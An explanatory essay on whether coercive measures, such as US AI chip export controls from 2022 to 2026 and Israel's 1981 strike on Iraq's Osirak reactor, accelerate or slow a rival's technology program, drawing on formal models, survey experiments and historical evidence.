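# When Pressure on a Rival's AI Program Speeds It Up Instead of Slowing It Down

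## What it means for pressure to backfire

Governments that fear a rival's technology sometimes use coercive measures, meaning steps to stop or slow the rival's program against its will. They refuse to sell it parts and machines, cut off its money through sanctions, sabotage its equipment, and on a few occasions have bombed the site. States developed most of these measures against nuclear weapons programs. Since 2022 the United States has applied the milder ones to artificial intelligence, mainly by restricting the computer chips that China can buy. A coercive measure backfires when the target reaches a given capability sooner than it would have without interference.

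People disagree about whether the American chip controls have backfired, and the two sides often point to the same events. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, includes both views. It says the controls disrupted Chinese chipmaking, with price spikes and job cuts, and "briefly set back" the industry, but also prompted an all-out, state-backed drive for self-sufficiency that could eventually overtake Western technology. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that controls make computing power harder and more expensive to get in the short term, but give restricted countries a strong incentive to develop their own.

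These claims are compatible. A control can deprive an industry of what it needs this year and also bring it customers and subsidies for the next ten years. To judge whether the program is now faster or slower, one first has to specify which activity to measure.

### Four senses of acceleration

Someone who claims that pressure accelerated a program may mean any of these:

1. *Effort.* The target spends more money, assigns more people, or moves the program up its list of priorities.
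2. *Self-sufficiency.* The target makes at home a larger share of what it uses. Replacing a denied foreign product with a domestic one is indigenous substitution.
3. *Capability at a given date.* The target can do more by, say, 2030 than it otherwise could have.
4. *The gap to the rival.* The target stands closer to the leader than it otherwise would.

The first two can rise while the target does worse on the other two. In an invented example, a country owns 50 units of AI computing power, nearly all of it on imported chips, and its rival owns 100. Without pressure, the country would own 300 units in five years and the rival 600. When the rival stops selling chips to the country, the country triples its spending on chipmaking, and its factories produce three times what they otherwise would have.

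| | Today | In five years, no embargo | In five years, embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on chipmaking | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Computing power on home-made chips | 5 | 30 | 90 |
| Computing power on foreign chips | 45 | 270 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 300 | 100 |
| Home-made share | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Rival's total | 100 | 600 | 600 |

The embargoed country has tripled its effort and become nearly self-sufficient. Its computing power has doubled since the embargo began, and the news is most likely to report that figure. But it has a third of the computing power it would have had without the embargo, and its rival's lead has grown from twofold to sixfold.

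Pressure can also backfire in only one of the third and fourth senses, because the gap depends on both parties. CSIS notes that American and allied chip firms lost revenue from China that helps pay for their research. If that loss slowed them enough, the gap could shrink even as the target fell behind its own earlier path.

Much of the public argument switches between these senses. CSIS's case for Chinese progress includes China's output of research papers on chip design and production, which is twice that of the United States (effort), a Huawei phone with 33 Chinese components and 5 foreign ones (self-sufficiency), and an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that roughly matched the leading American ones (the gap). Each may be true, but none measures where China would have been without the controls. Backfire is a claim in the third sense, so evidence for the other senses bears on it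 only indirectly.

Whether pressure backfired also depends on when one measures. After three years, a program can be behind where it would have been without the pressure, and after ten years it can be ahead. CSIS considers roughly this course possible for Chinese chips. AI has no single milestone as obvious as a nuclear program's first bomb, so the answer may also depend on which capability one tracks.

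### Coercion, denial and the counterfactual

Coercion can work on a program through denial or persuasion. Denial slows the program by withholding or destroying what it needs, whatever its leaders want. Persuasion convinces the leaders to stop because the program will do them more harm than good. An air strike can do both, since it wrecks equipment and threatens further strikes. Export controls rely mostly on denial, while proposals to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it rely mostly on persuasion.

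Denying a rival resources such as chips leaves its AI program with less to work with, but may also make its government more determined to succeed. A government that used foreign chips because they were convenient may decide that its survival depends on making its own. The pressure backfires only if this added determination speeds the program up more than the lost resources slow it down.

To judge whether pressure backfired, we need to compare what the target did with what it would have done, and when, without the pressure. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, and it is easy to leave out. For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the first industrial revolution, which completely failed to keep the technology from rivals in the United States and continental Europe. This is good evidence that such controls don't last forever, but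 it does little to show whether the rivals got their machines earlier or later than they would have without the restrictions.

Programs that were already under way also make it harder to measure how much pressure backfired. According to CSET, a Georgetown research centre, the United States tightened its chip controls partly because China was already building up its own industry under the "Made in China 2025" plan. Some of the effort that followed the controls would therefore have happened anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the pressure.

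Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to make part of this precise. The paper models a developer's decision to withhold an AI model, not a chip embargo, but the reasoning carries over. Withholding delays only those actors who lack another route to something comparable. Suppose an actor has several independent routes, such as its own development, theft, or purchase through intermediaries, and that route $j$ succeeds at a constant rate of $\lambda_j$ per year. The actor takes whichever comes first, so its expected wait is

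$$\frac{1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots}$$

If imports have a rate of 0.5 per year and home development a rate of 0.25, the target's expected wait is 1/0.75 years, or sixteen months. An embargo that blocks imports raises the wait to 1/0.25, or four years, if the home rate stays the same. The embargo backfires only if the target more than triples its home rate, to above 0.75. If the import rate had been only 0.05, an increase of just over one fifth in the home rate would have been enough. On this model, backfire is therefore most plausible where the blocked route was not going to deliver much.

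The assumption of independence is the weak point, because an embargo can also change the home rate. It may lower the rate by cutting off imported machines that help build a domestic industry, but it may also raise it by blocking imported chips that take customers from domestic producers. Much of the dispute over chips is about which effect is stronger, which is an empirical question.

### Why AI depends on chips, tools and memory

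GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a chip as a piece of semiconductor, usually smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. Training and running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the processing power available for this work is called "compute". Graphics processing units, or GPUs, can do many of these multiplications at once, which ordinary processors cannot. The American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the computing needs of large AI models double every six to ten months.

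A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so leading AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor with a very wide connection to it. Memory has become the tighter constraint over time. By the same study's measurements, the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 1.4 years, while the rate at which they could move data to and from memory took about 3.3 years or more to double.

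Chipmaking machines print and etch circuit patterns on discs of silicon. According to CSET, only the United States and a small number of allies produce advanced chips and many of the inputs needed to make them, which is why export controls are possible. The machines are also easier to control than the chips. CSIS points out that chipmaking equipment is heavy, comes in small quantities, and is hard to transport, install and maintain, whereas manufacturers make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them in other goods.

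A company can use AI chips and models without possessing them. It can rent chips in another country over the internet, and it can use a finished model through its developer's servers. The more recent American controls deal with both kinds of access.

### Two routes to a nuclear weapon

Much of the evidence about backfire comes from nuclear programs, where the scarce ingredient is fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. There are two main ways to get it.

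One is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and to around 90 per cent for a typical weapon. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers connect hundreds or thousands in a chain. Most of the work comes early, so uranium enriched to 20 per cent has already had roughly nine tenths of the separation work that weapons-grade material needs.

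The other way to get material for a bomb is to use a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can then separate from the used fuel. A reactor is large and conspicuous, but a state can put enrichment centrifuges in a modest hall or under a mountain, and can spread them over several sites. A state that loses its reactor can still enrich uranium, and the long argument over Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is largely about that.

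### US controls from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the American export controls. It can require a licence for a type of product, a destination, a use, or a named customer, and many such customers are on its Entity List. Where it applies a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses the licence. Earlier measures often targeted individual companies. In 2019, for example, the first Trump administration cut off the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei from US technology, including chips.

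According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the rules of 7 October 2022 required licences to send China advanced computing chips, items for supercomputers, and equipment for factories making chips beyond certain thresholds. The threshold for logic chips, which do calculations, was the "16 or 14 nanometre" generation or newer. For memory chips, it was 18 nanometres for one type and 128 layers for another. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. The rules also barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence, and covered parts that Chinese firms could use to build their own chipmaking equipment.

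The bureau restricted an AI chip only if it could transfer data to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure that later rules named total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula for TPP as trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, times two, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, just above the threshold. Nvidia then slowed the connections on its restricted chips and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800.

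In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer-rate condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, so that designers could not avoid the controls by making smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world and restricted more types of chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

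The US government reversed two of its controls on AI chips in 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with controls on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Caixin Global (2025) reported that in April the government told Nvidia it needed a special licence to export the H20, a still weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. According to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, the administration reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia had agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue.

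On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. According to JD Supra, a rule of 15 January 2026 put the policy into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. Exporters must certify that American customers will not have to wait, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip available in the United States has 3.54 times the TPP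 of the H200, compared with 23.6 times that of the H20.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended controls to AI models themselves by sending the developer Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which, as Lawfare explains, imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Unlike the chip rules, this requirement applied to allies as well as rivals. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5.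 The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Until 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent abroad many of the chips that they could not import. A rule that took effect that day requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Data centres already selling that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also adds a licence requirement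 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to companies with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. The document also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

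## What theory and experiments predict

Theorists have proposed several ways pressure might speed up a program by more than the lost resources slow it down, but most explain only why a target refuses to stop, not why it would go faster than before.

### Why a target might speed up

The most familiar mechanism is fear. A government that wanted a bomb for prestige may want it far more once a neighbour has attacked it, and may take money and engineers from other projects to get it. An attack has this effect only if the government's leaders think the capability will protect them. They may instead decide that the period just before they have a bomb is the most dangerous. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran's ability to build a weapon at short notice invited attack instead of deterring it.

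A target may also lose any assurance that stopping would help. If its leaders expect sanctions or air strikes whatever they do, they would gain nothing by giving up the capability.

Export controls can give local suppliers a protected home market. While the best foreign chips are on sale, a domestic chip designer struggles to find customers, so it earns little and learns slowly. An embargo gives it those customers. Suppose that every doubling of a firm's total output cuts its unit cost by a fifth. If the embargo leads the firm to make eight times as many chips as it otherwise would have, those three doublings cut its unit cost to about half of what it would have been. Bombing a reactor has no similar effect, because a nuclear weapons program has no customers to win. Nuclear history therefore offers very little evidence about this mechanism, which may be the most important one for chips.

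Finally, pressure can drive a program into hiding. A government that has suffered one attack may move its work underground, spread it over several sites and expel inspectors. But hidden work is usually slower and more expensive, since the teams can't buy equipment openly or talk freely. Concealment mainly protects a program from the next attack, so it makes the program faster only compared with what would have happened if that attack had succeeded.

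But the target has also lost inputs such as chips, machines and spare parts, and collaboration, including help from the foreign engineers who installed the machines and knew how to fix them. It pays more for whatever it can still get from smugglers or inferior local factories. These losses begin at once, whereas a new factory takes years to build, so the target usually falls behind before it can get ahead.

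### The speed-up needed to break even

Suppose a program advances by $g$ units a year. Pressure costs it $D$ years of progress, after which it advances by $g'$ units a year. By year $T$ it has covered $g'(T-D)$ units, compared with $gT$ if nobody had interfered. It is ahead only if

$$\frac{g'}{g} > \frac{T}{T-D}$$

The table gives the increase in pace that the target needs just to draw level.

| Progress lost | Level after 5 years | Level after 10 years | Level after 20 years |
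|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| 2 years | 67% | 25% | 11% |
| 4 years | 400% | 67% | 25% |

The same figures apply to a fixed goal. If a program is five years from a bomb and loses two years, it has to do five years' work in three to finish on the original date.

The shorter the time horizon, the more a rival must speed up to make up for lost time. Over twenty years, a modest increase in pace is enough to overcome a two-year setback. But someone who expects the next five years to be decisive, perhaps because AI will soon speed up its own development, should want evidence of a 67 per cent increase before believing that the pressure backfired.

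Progress speeds up by a smaller proportion than spending does, because good engineers are scarce and some steps have to wait for others. If pace rose with the square root of spending, for example, a 67 per cent increase in pace would take 2.8 times the money, and a 25 per cent increase about 1.6 times. The square root is only a guess, but the gain must be less than proportional, so a report that a government has doubled its chip budget doesn't show that it has doubled its rate of progress.

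The formula makes the strong assumption that the unpressured pace, $g$, is known and constant. If the program was nearly dormant, $g$ is tiny and almost any serious effort will exceed the required ratio. If the government was already planning to speed up, as China's was, $g$ should be that higher pace. The formula also treats the loss as a single event, which fits an air strike better than an embargo. An embargo does damage year after year, and the country imposing it can tighten it, as the United States did with its chip controls. For an embargo, $g'$ has to be the pace after subtracting the continuing damage.

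It also assumes that progress is linear. If capability instead grows by a steady percentage each year, the inequality stays the same but $g$ and $g'$ become growth rates, and a higher growth rate is much harder to sustain than a higher yearly output. Suppose a country's computing power would have doubled every year. After a two-year standstill, it would have to double about every nine and a half months to reach the level it would otherwise have had in year ten.

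Compounding also makes the setback worse for a target that only returns to its old growth rate. Under linear growth, the target stays two years' work behind, which matters less as the total rises. If capability doubles every year, the target stays at a quarter of the level it would have reached, and the absolute shortfall grows every year. To close the gap in a single burst of effort, the target would have to quadruple its capability.

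### A rival that watches and may strike

The formula takes the coercer's behaviour as given. In practice the coercer watches the program and decides whether to do something worse.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state that can build up its military power while a rival considers a preventive attack, meaning a strike against a threat that has yet to develop. If the rival can see any buildup perfectly, the state doesn't arm, because it knows that arming would bring on a war, and peace holds. If the rival can miss the buildup, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

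Secrecy therefore gives a state less reason to hold back, because it may escape attack if it arms and be attacked even if it doesn't. This is worrying for AI because satellites can photograph a chip factory but can't show what a data centre is training.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a weapons program with two stages. In each period, the state developing the weapon (the target) completes the first stage with probability $\varepsilon$ or, if it has already done so, the second with probability $\lambda$. Its rival sometimes learns which stage the program has reached and otherwise receives no information. The two states also bargain over a disputed prize in each period, and each one's share depends on how well it would do in a war.

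Suppose the rival would win a war with probability 0.9 now but only 0.6 once the target has the bomb, and that war would cost the target 3 per cent of the prize. By the formulas in Bas and Coe's appendix, the bomb raises the target's share from less than 7 per cent to 37 per cent. Running the program costs nothing in the model, so unless the two sides have a deal, the target always works on it. If the expected loss of bargaining power is large enough to justify a war, the rival attacks when it learns that the program has reached the second stage, or when it has gone too long without news. After $i$ periods of silence, it estimates the probability that the program is in the second stage as

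$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{i-j}\,\varepsilon\,(1-\lambda)^{j}}{(1-\varepsilon)^{i}+\sum_{j=1}^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{i-j}\,\varepsilon\,(1-\lambda)^{j}}$$

The sum is the probability that the target finished the first stage at some point but has not finished the second. The other term in the denominator is the probability that it is still in the first stage. The rival can rule out a finished bomb because, in the model, everyone learns of one immediately.

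Bas and Coe conclude that policies meant to prevent proliferation by delaying a program "may instead encourage it". A slower program worries the rival less, so the rival waits longer before attacking, and the program has more years to succeed. To see how large the effect can be in a hypothetical case, suppose the rival never receives intelligence about the program and attacks as soon as it is two-thirds sure that the program has reached the second stage. Export controls then halve the program's yearly chance of completing the first stage.

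| | No export controls | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of completing stage one | 30% | 15% |
| Yearly chance of completing stage two | 10% | 10% |
| Rival attacks, if there is still no bomb, after | 4 years | 10 years |
| Chance of a bomb within 4 years | 20% | 12% |
| Chance of a bomb before any attack | 20% | 39% |

After four years the controls appear to have worked. But from the sixth year onwards, the target is more likely to have a bomb than it would have been without them. This is because the controls postponed the strike, not because the target's scientists worked any faster.

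Two assumptions in the model limit how well it applies to real cases. The first is that war ends the program for good, but much of the dispute about the strike on Iraq's reactor is over whether force does this. The second is that the target always works at full effort, so fear cannot make it try harder. The result therefore depends entirely on the coercer having a harsher option that it would actually have used. If the United States was never going to go beyond export controls on Chinese AI, the controls could not have postponed a strike.

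Bas and Coe also tested whether states watch and wait in this way. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, they used 219 cases in which someone had estimated how close a program was to success. In peacetime, the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6 per cent when the estimate was under four years and 1.9 per cent when it was longer. States were also over fourteen times more likely to seriously consider an attack when the estimate was under four years. These results support the claim that rivals hold off until a program looks close to success, but they don't show whether delaying a program makes a bomb more likely in the end.

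The prospect of negotiation can also keep a program going. In a separate paper, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to strike nonproliferation deals when a program is rudimentary or seems nearly finished, and that the late deals have to be more generous. A target that expects a generous offer later will turn down a modest one now and continue its work. But pressure is still useful in this theory, because the two sides can reach a deal only if they would otherwise face a damaging conflict.

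Covert sabotage might avoid some of these problems. Davis, Vicic and Mehta (2025), inspired by Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, model an attack that the target doesn't notice. The target's engineers see their equipment failing and conclude that they are less competent than they thought. If sanctions are also making the program expensive, the government may decide that it isn't worth continuing. This depends on the sabotage staying hidden. Once the engineers discover it, they can blame the failures on the attack instead of themselves, and the government has a new reason to be afraid.

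### Threats without assurances

The United States has often failed to coerce much weaker states. Scholars have usually looked for the cause in threats that the target didn't believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that the target must also believe it will be left alone if it complies, and that power makes this harder to believe because a state strong enough to carry out any threat is also strong enough to make another demand later.

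A small calculation shows why both matter. Let the capability be worth $V$ to the target and let punishment cost it $P$. If it defies the demand, it suffers punishment with probability $t$. If it complies, it suffers punishment anyway with probability $a$. It does better to comply only if

$$(t-a)P > V$$

If the punishment would hurt the target twice as much as the capability would benefit it, coercion works only if $t-a$ exceeds 0.5. A moderately strong coercer with $t = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$ succeeds because the difference is 0.8, while a stronger one with $t = 1$ and $a = 0.6$ fails because the difference is only 0.4, even though its threat is certain.

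Cebul and colleagues cite Iraq, whose foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to UN weapons inspectors that his country had no guarantee against another attack whether it cooperated or not. Before dismantling his nuclear program in 2003, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, repeatedly sought and received assurances that Washington would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime, which presumably made such assurances less credible elsewhere.

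The political scientist Todd Sechser explains the same failures differently. He argues that a weak state fights back to earn a reputation for toughness, which may discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues think this explanation is needlessly complicated. If the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can.

They tested their theory in a nationally representative survey of Americans, who read about a hypothetical dispute with China. The scenarios varied China's relative power and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threats more credible and the assurances less so, while a history of restraint made the assurances more credible.

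This explains why a target keeps going, but not why it would go faster. For it to speed up, the finished capability has to make punishment less likely, so that each year without it is dangerous. Nuclear weapons plausibly have this effect, but it isn't obvious that a bigger stock of AI chips does. Still, a government that expects the next embargo to be worse has good reason to build chip factories before it arrives.

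American chip policy has offered little assurance, since the government reversed it more than once in 2025. A Chinese company that can buy an approved chip today does not know whether it can buy the next one. Renewed sales may therefore not remove the motive to develop a domestic alternative, though they do take customers away from it.

### Economies that insulate themselves

Economic coercion works by threatening to cut off something for which the target has no good substitute. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) show that the forces that make trade profitable also make countries dependent in this way. When many countries use the same supplier, economies of scale make that supplier better and leave its competitors as poor substitutes. Governments that see the danger may start reshaping their economies to reduce it long before anyone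 imposes a control, which the paper calls anti-coercion policy.

Clayton and colleagues describe a trade-off between the gains from trade and economic security. A country that insulates itself this way can be better off overall, but it gives up cheaper or better foreign goods. For chips, the straightforward prediction is a higher domestic share and less computing power for the money, at least until local producers learn enough to catch up. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect indigenous substitution under pressure, but no general reason to expect backfire.

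In this theory, the dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply of an input, so a target can escape much of that power by finding other sources for a few key goods. When many countries do this without coordinating, they fragment world trade inefficiently, but Clayton and colleagues estimate that a little well-chosen diversification would greatly improve a country's security.

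A second supplier weakens a threat because the target can survive if the main supplier stops selling, but it does much less to replace what the main supplier sold. A country that makes a tenth of its own AI chips may be able to keep its military and most important laboratories running through an embargo, and can refuse demands it would once have had to accept. It still lacks the other nine tenths, however. Partial self-sufficiency can therefore defeat an embargo meant to change a country's policy while leaving one meant to deny it chips almost fully effective.

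### Do threats make people more determined?

Most theories of coercion assume that people are less willing to resist when they stand to lose more by it. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested this in an experiment with 1,761 Americans recruited in February 2016 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They registered the design and analysis in advance.

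All respondents read about a tense dispute over America's right to conduct military operations in the East China Sea. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The first group, a control, read nothing more. The second read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. The third read that a Chinese plane had made dangerous passes and hit an American plane, killing the American pilot, and the fourth read that the same passes had narrowly missed. The fifth read that an American pilot had died in a storm on a routine flight. Respondents then answered four questions about how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

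| Share willing to | Control | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |
| Accept some economic costs | 57% | 66% |

The death of one pilot raised support for force from a minority to a clear majority. These effects were roughly six to ten times as large as the effect of telling people that the United States was militarily superior to China in the region rather than inferior. Few people were willing to accept any risk of war, however high, though their share rose from 3 to 6 per cent.

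An attack may also change people's minds by giving them information about the attacker, and those who read about the attack did judge China's intentions to be more aggressive. To control for this, Dafoe and colleagues included the collision and the near miss. China behaved the same way in both, and whether someone died was a matter of chance. The two groups held about the same beliefs about China's intentions and strength, yet support for force was 58 per cent after the collision and 46 per cent after the near miss. Willingness to bear economic costs was 66 per cent after the collision and 58 per cent after the near miss. Willingness to accept military deaths and the risk of war was also higher after the collision, but those differences were small enough that chance could explain them.

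The storm scenario tested another explanation, that people simply dislike losing something for nothing. It had no detectable effect on any of the four measures. A death hardened people's resolve only when it happened in a confrontation. When asked for their reasons, respondents in the attack and collision groups gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the pilot, and less to avoiding war. Avoiding a deadly conflict was still the most important consideration overall.

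The researchers attribute the effect to honour and reputation. They don't claim that provocation always outweighs the fear of further harm, and they didn't establish when it does. Based on historical cases, they suggest that an act provokes more when it is aggressive, damaging, disrespectful, explicit, public and intentional, when the perpetrator doesn't apologise, and above all when it kills someone. An air strike on a laboratory could meet all of these conditions. Export controls are public and deliberate, and the target may well find them insulting, but they don't kill anyone. Sabotage doesn't provoke the target while it goes undetected, but it can kill people and may later be discovered.

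### From public anger to research budgets

These experiments measured whether ordinary people would support force in a dispute at sea. They did not ask about government spending on semiconductor research. The closest question was about willingness to bear economic costs, since replacing foreign technology means putting up with expensive and inferior goods for years. That willingness rose by 9 percentage points after the attack, the smallest increase of the four. People also answered shortly after reading the story, so the experiments don't show whether any anger would last long enough to keep a chip program funded until it produced results.

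The researchers obtained similar results in earlier pilot studies, one of them in China, which makes the American sample less of a problem. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu, O'Keefe and Weiss (2022) used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment to study how Chinese citizens judge leaders who denounce foreign provocations. They argue that a leader who invokes a provocation, even a remembered or exaggerated one, meets more disapproval if tough action doesn't follow, so the public doesn't simply rally behind its leaders.

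Chinese leaders who describe chip controls as an attack on the nation may therefore find it harder not to respond. A large fund for domestic chipmaking would be an attractive response, since it looks defiant and carries little risk of war. Public anger could then affect research budgets even if few people have an opinion about research. But this is conjecture, and leaders have easier options. In the two Chinese experiments in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that come to nothing. *Can China Back Down?*, a survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict with Japan, suggests that leaders could also calm the public by threatening economic sanctions, accepting UN mediation or appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation.

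Officials, not survey respondents, decide how much to spend on chips or centrifuges, and they may need no public pressure to act. In five surveys, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that internet users and elites were more hawkish than the general public. If officials share these views, foreign pressure could raise a program's budget quickly. How much sooner the program would succeed depends on what the money can still buy.

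## Iraq and Syria after their reactors were bombed

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Saddam Hussein gave his nuclear scientists many times more money and staff than before, but they produced little for about six years. Those who think the strike backfired cite the increased funding, while those who think it worked note that Iraq never got a bomb. Both sides have their facts right but disagree about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone.

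### The reactor and its inspectors

According to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005), Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor whose core sat in a pool of ordinary water, and a much smaller reactor for training. Pool reactors like Osirak have few neutrons to spare for turning uranium-238 into plutonium.

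Reiter collects several estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made if Iraq had evaded the inspectors. He writes that even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, and that Iraq may not have been able to build such a bomb.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2 years 6 months |
| France | 4 kg | 1 year 3 months |
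| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The range is wide partly because plutonium output depended on how boldly Iraq cheated. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA calculated that Iraq could produce about 1 kilogram a year by loading natural uranium into empty positions in the core. Surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium might have yielded as much as 10 kilograms, but the agency strongly doubted that Iraq could build one without the French or the inspectors noticing.

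*Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by former State Department official Bennett Ramberg and published by the Arms Control Association, lists the safeguards on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq had accepted regular visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), cameras around the core, seals on the fuel rods and French management of the reactor until 1989. France had promised to withhold new fuel if it found evidence of misuse.

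The fuel offered a quicker route to a bomb. One reactor load was about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 per cent, and France delivered that much in 1980. But the French had secretly taken precautions, including irradiating the fuel in advance to make it dangerous to handle and so harder to divert, according to a National Security Archive history that appears in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). France also wanted Iraq to switch to a new fuel called Caramel, which was enriched to only 7 per cent and useless in a bomb, but Iraq at first refused.

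### An ambition without a program

Saddam wanted nuclear weapons well before 1981. *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), by the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, draws on Iraqi records that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. At a private meeting in March 1979, Saddam told senior officials that Iraq would seek a bomb from "our Soviet friends". He thought it would neutralise Israel's nuclear weapons and let Arab armies fight a long conventional war to recover the land lost in 1967. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), also by Brands and Palkki, concludes that his interest in the bomb centred on offensive aims like this one. Fear of attack therefore can't have created his ambition, though it may have made it more urgent.

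Reiter goes further and reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, later called a "professional liar". Others have defended Hamza, but his account alone is weak evidence for such an important claim.

The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several of the scientists after 2003 and found no such determination. Ramberg quotes her judgement that Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapons capability was "both directionless and disorganized" just before the strike. Saddam had imprisoned two of his senior scientists, including the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, and the war with Iran was draining the budget. But the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) reports that Iraq made critical progress in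 1979 and 1980, using French and Italian technology. The two descriptions can both be accurate, because Iraq was acquiring laboratories and fuel but had not yet given anyone the job of turning them into a bomb.

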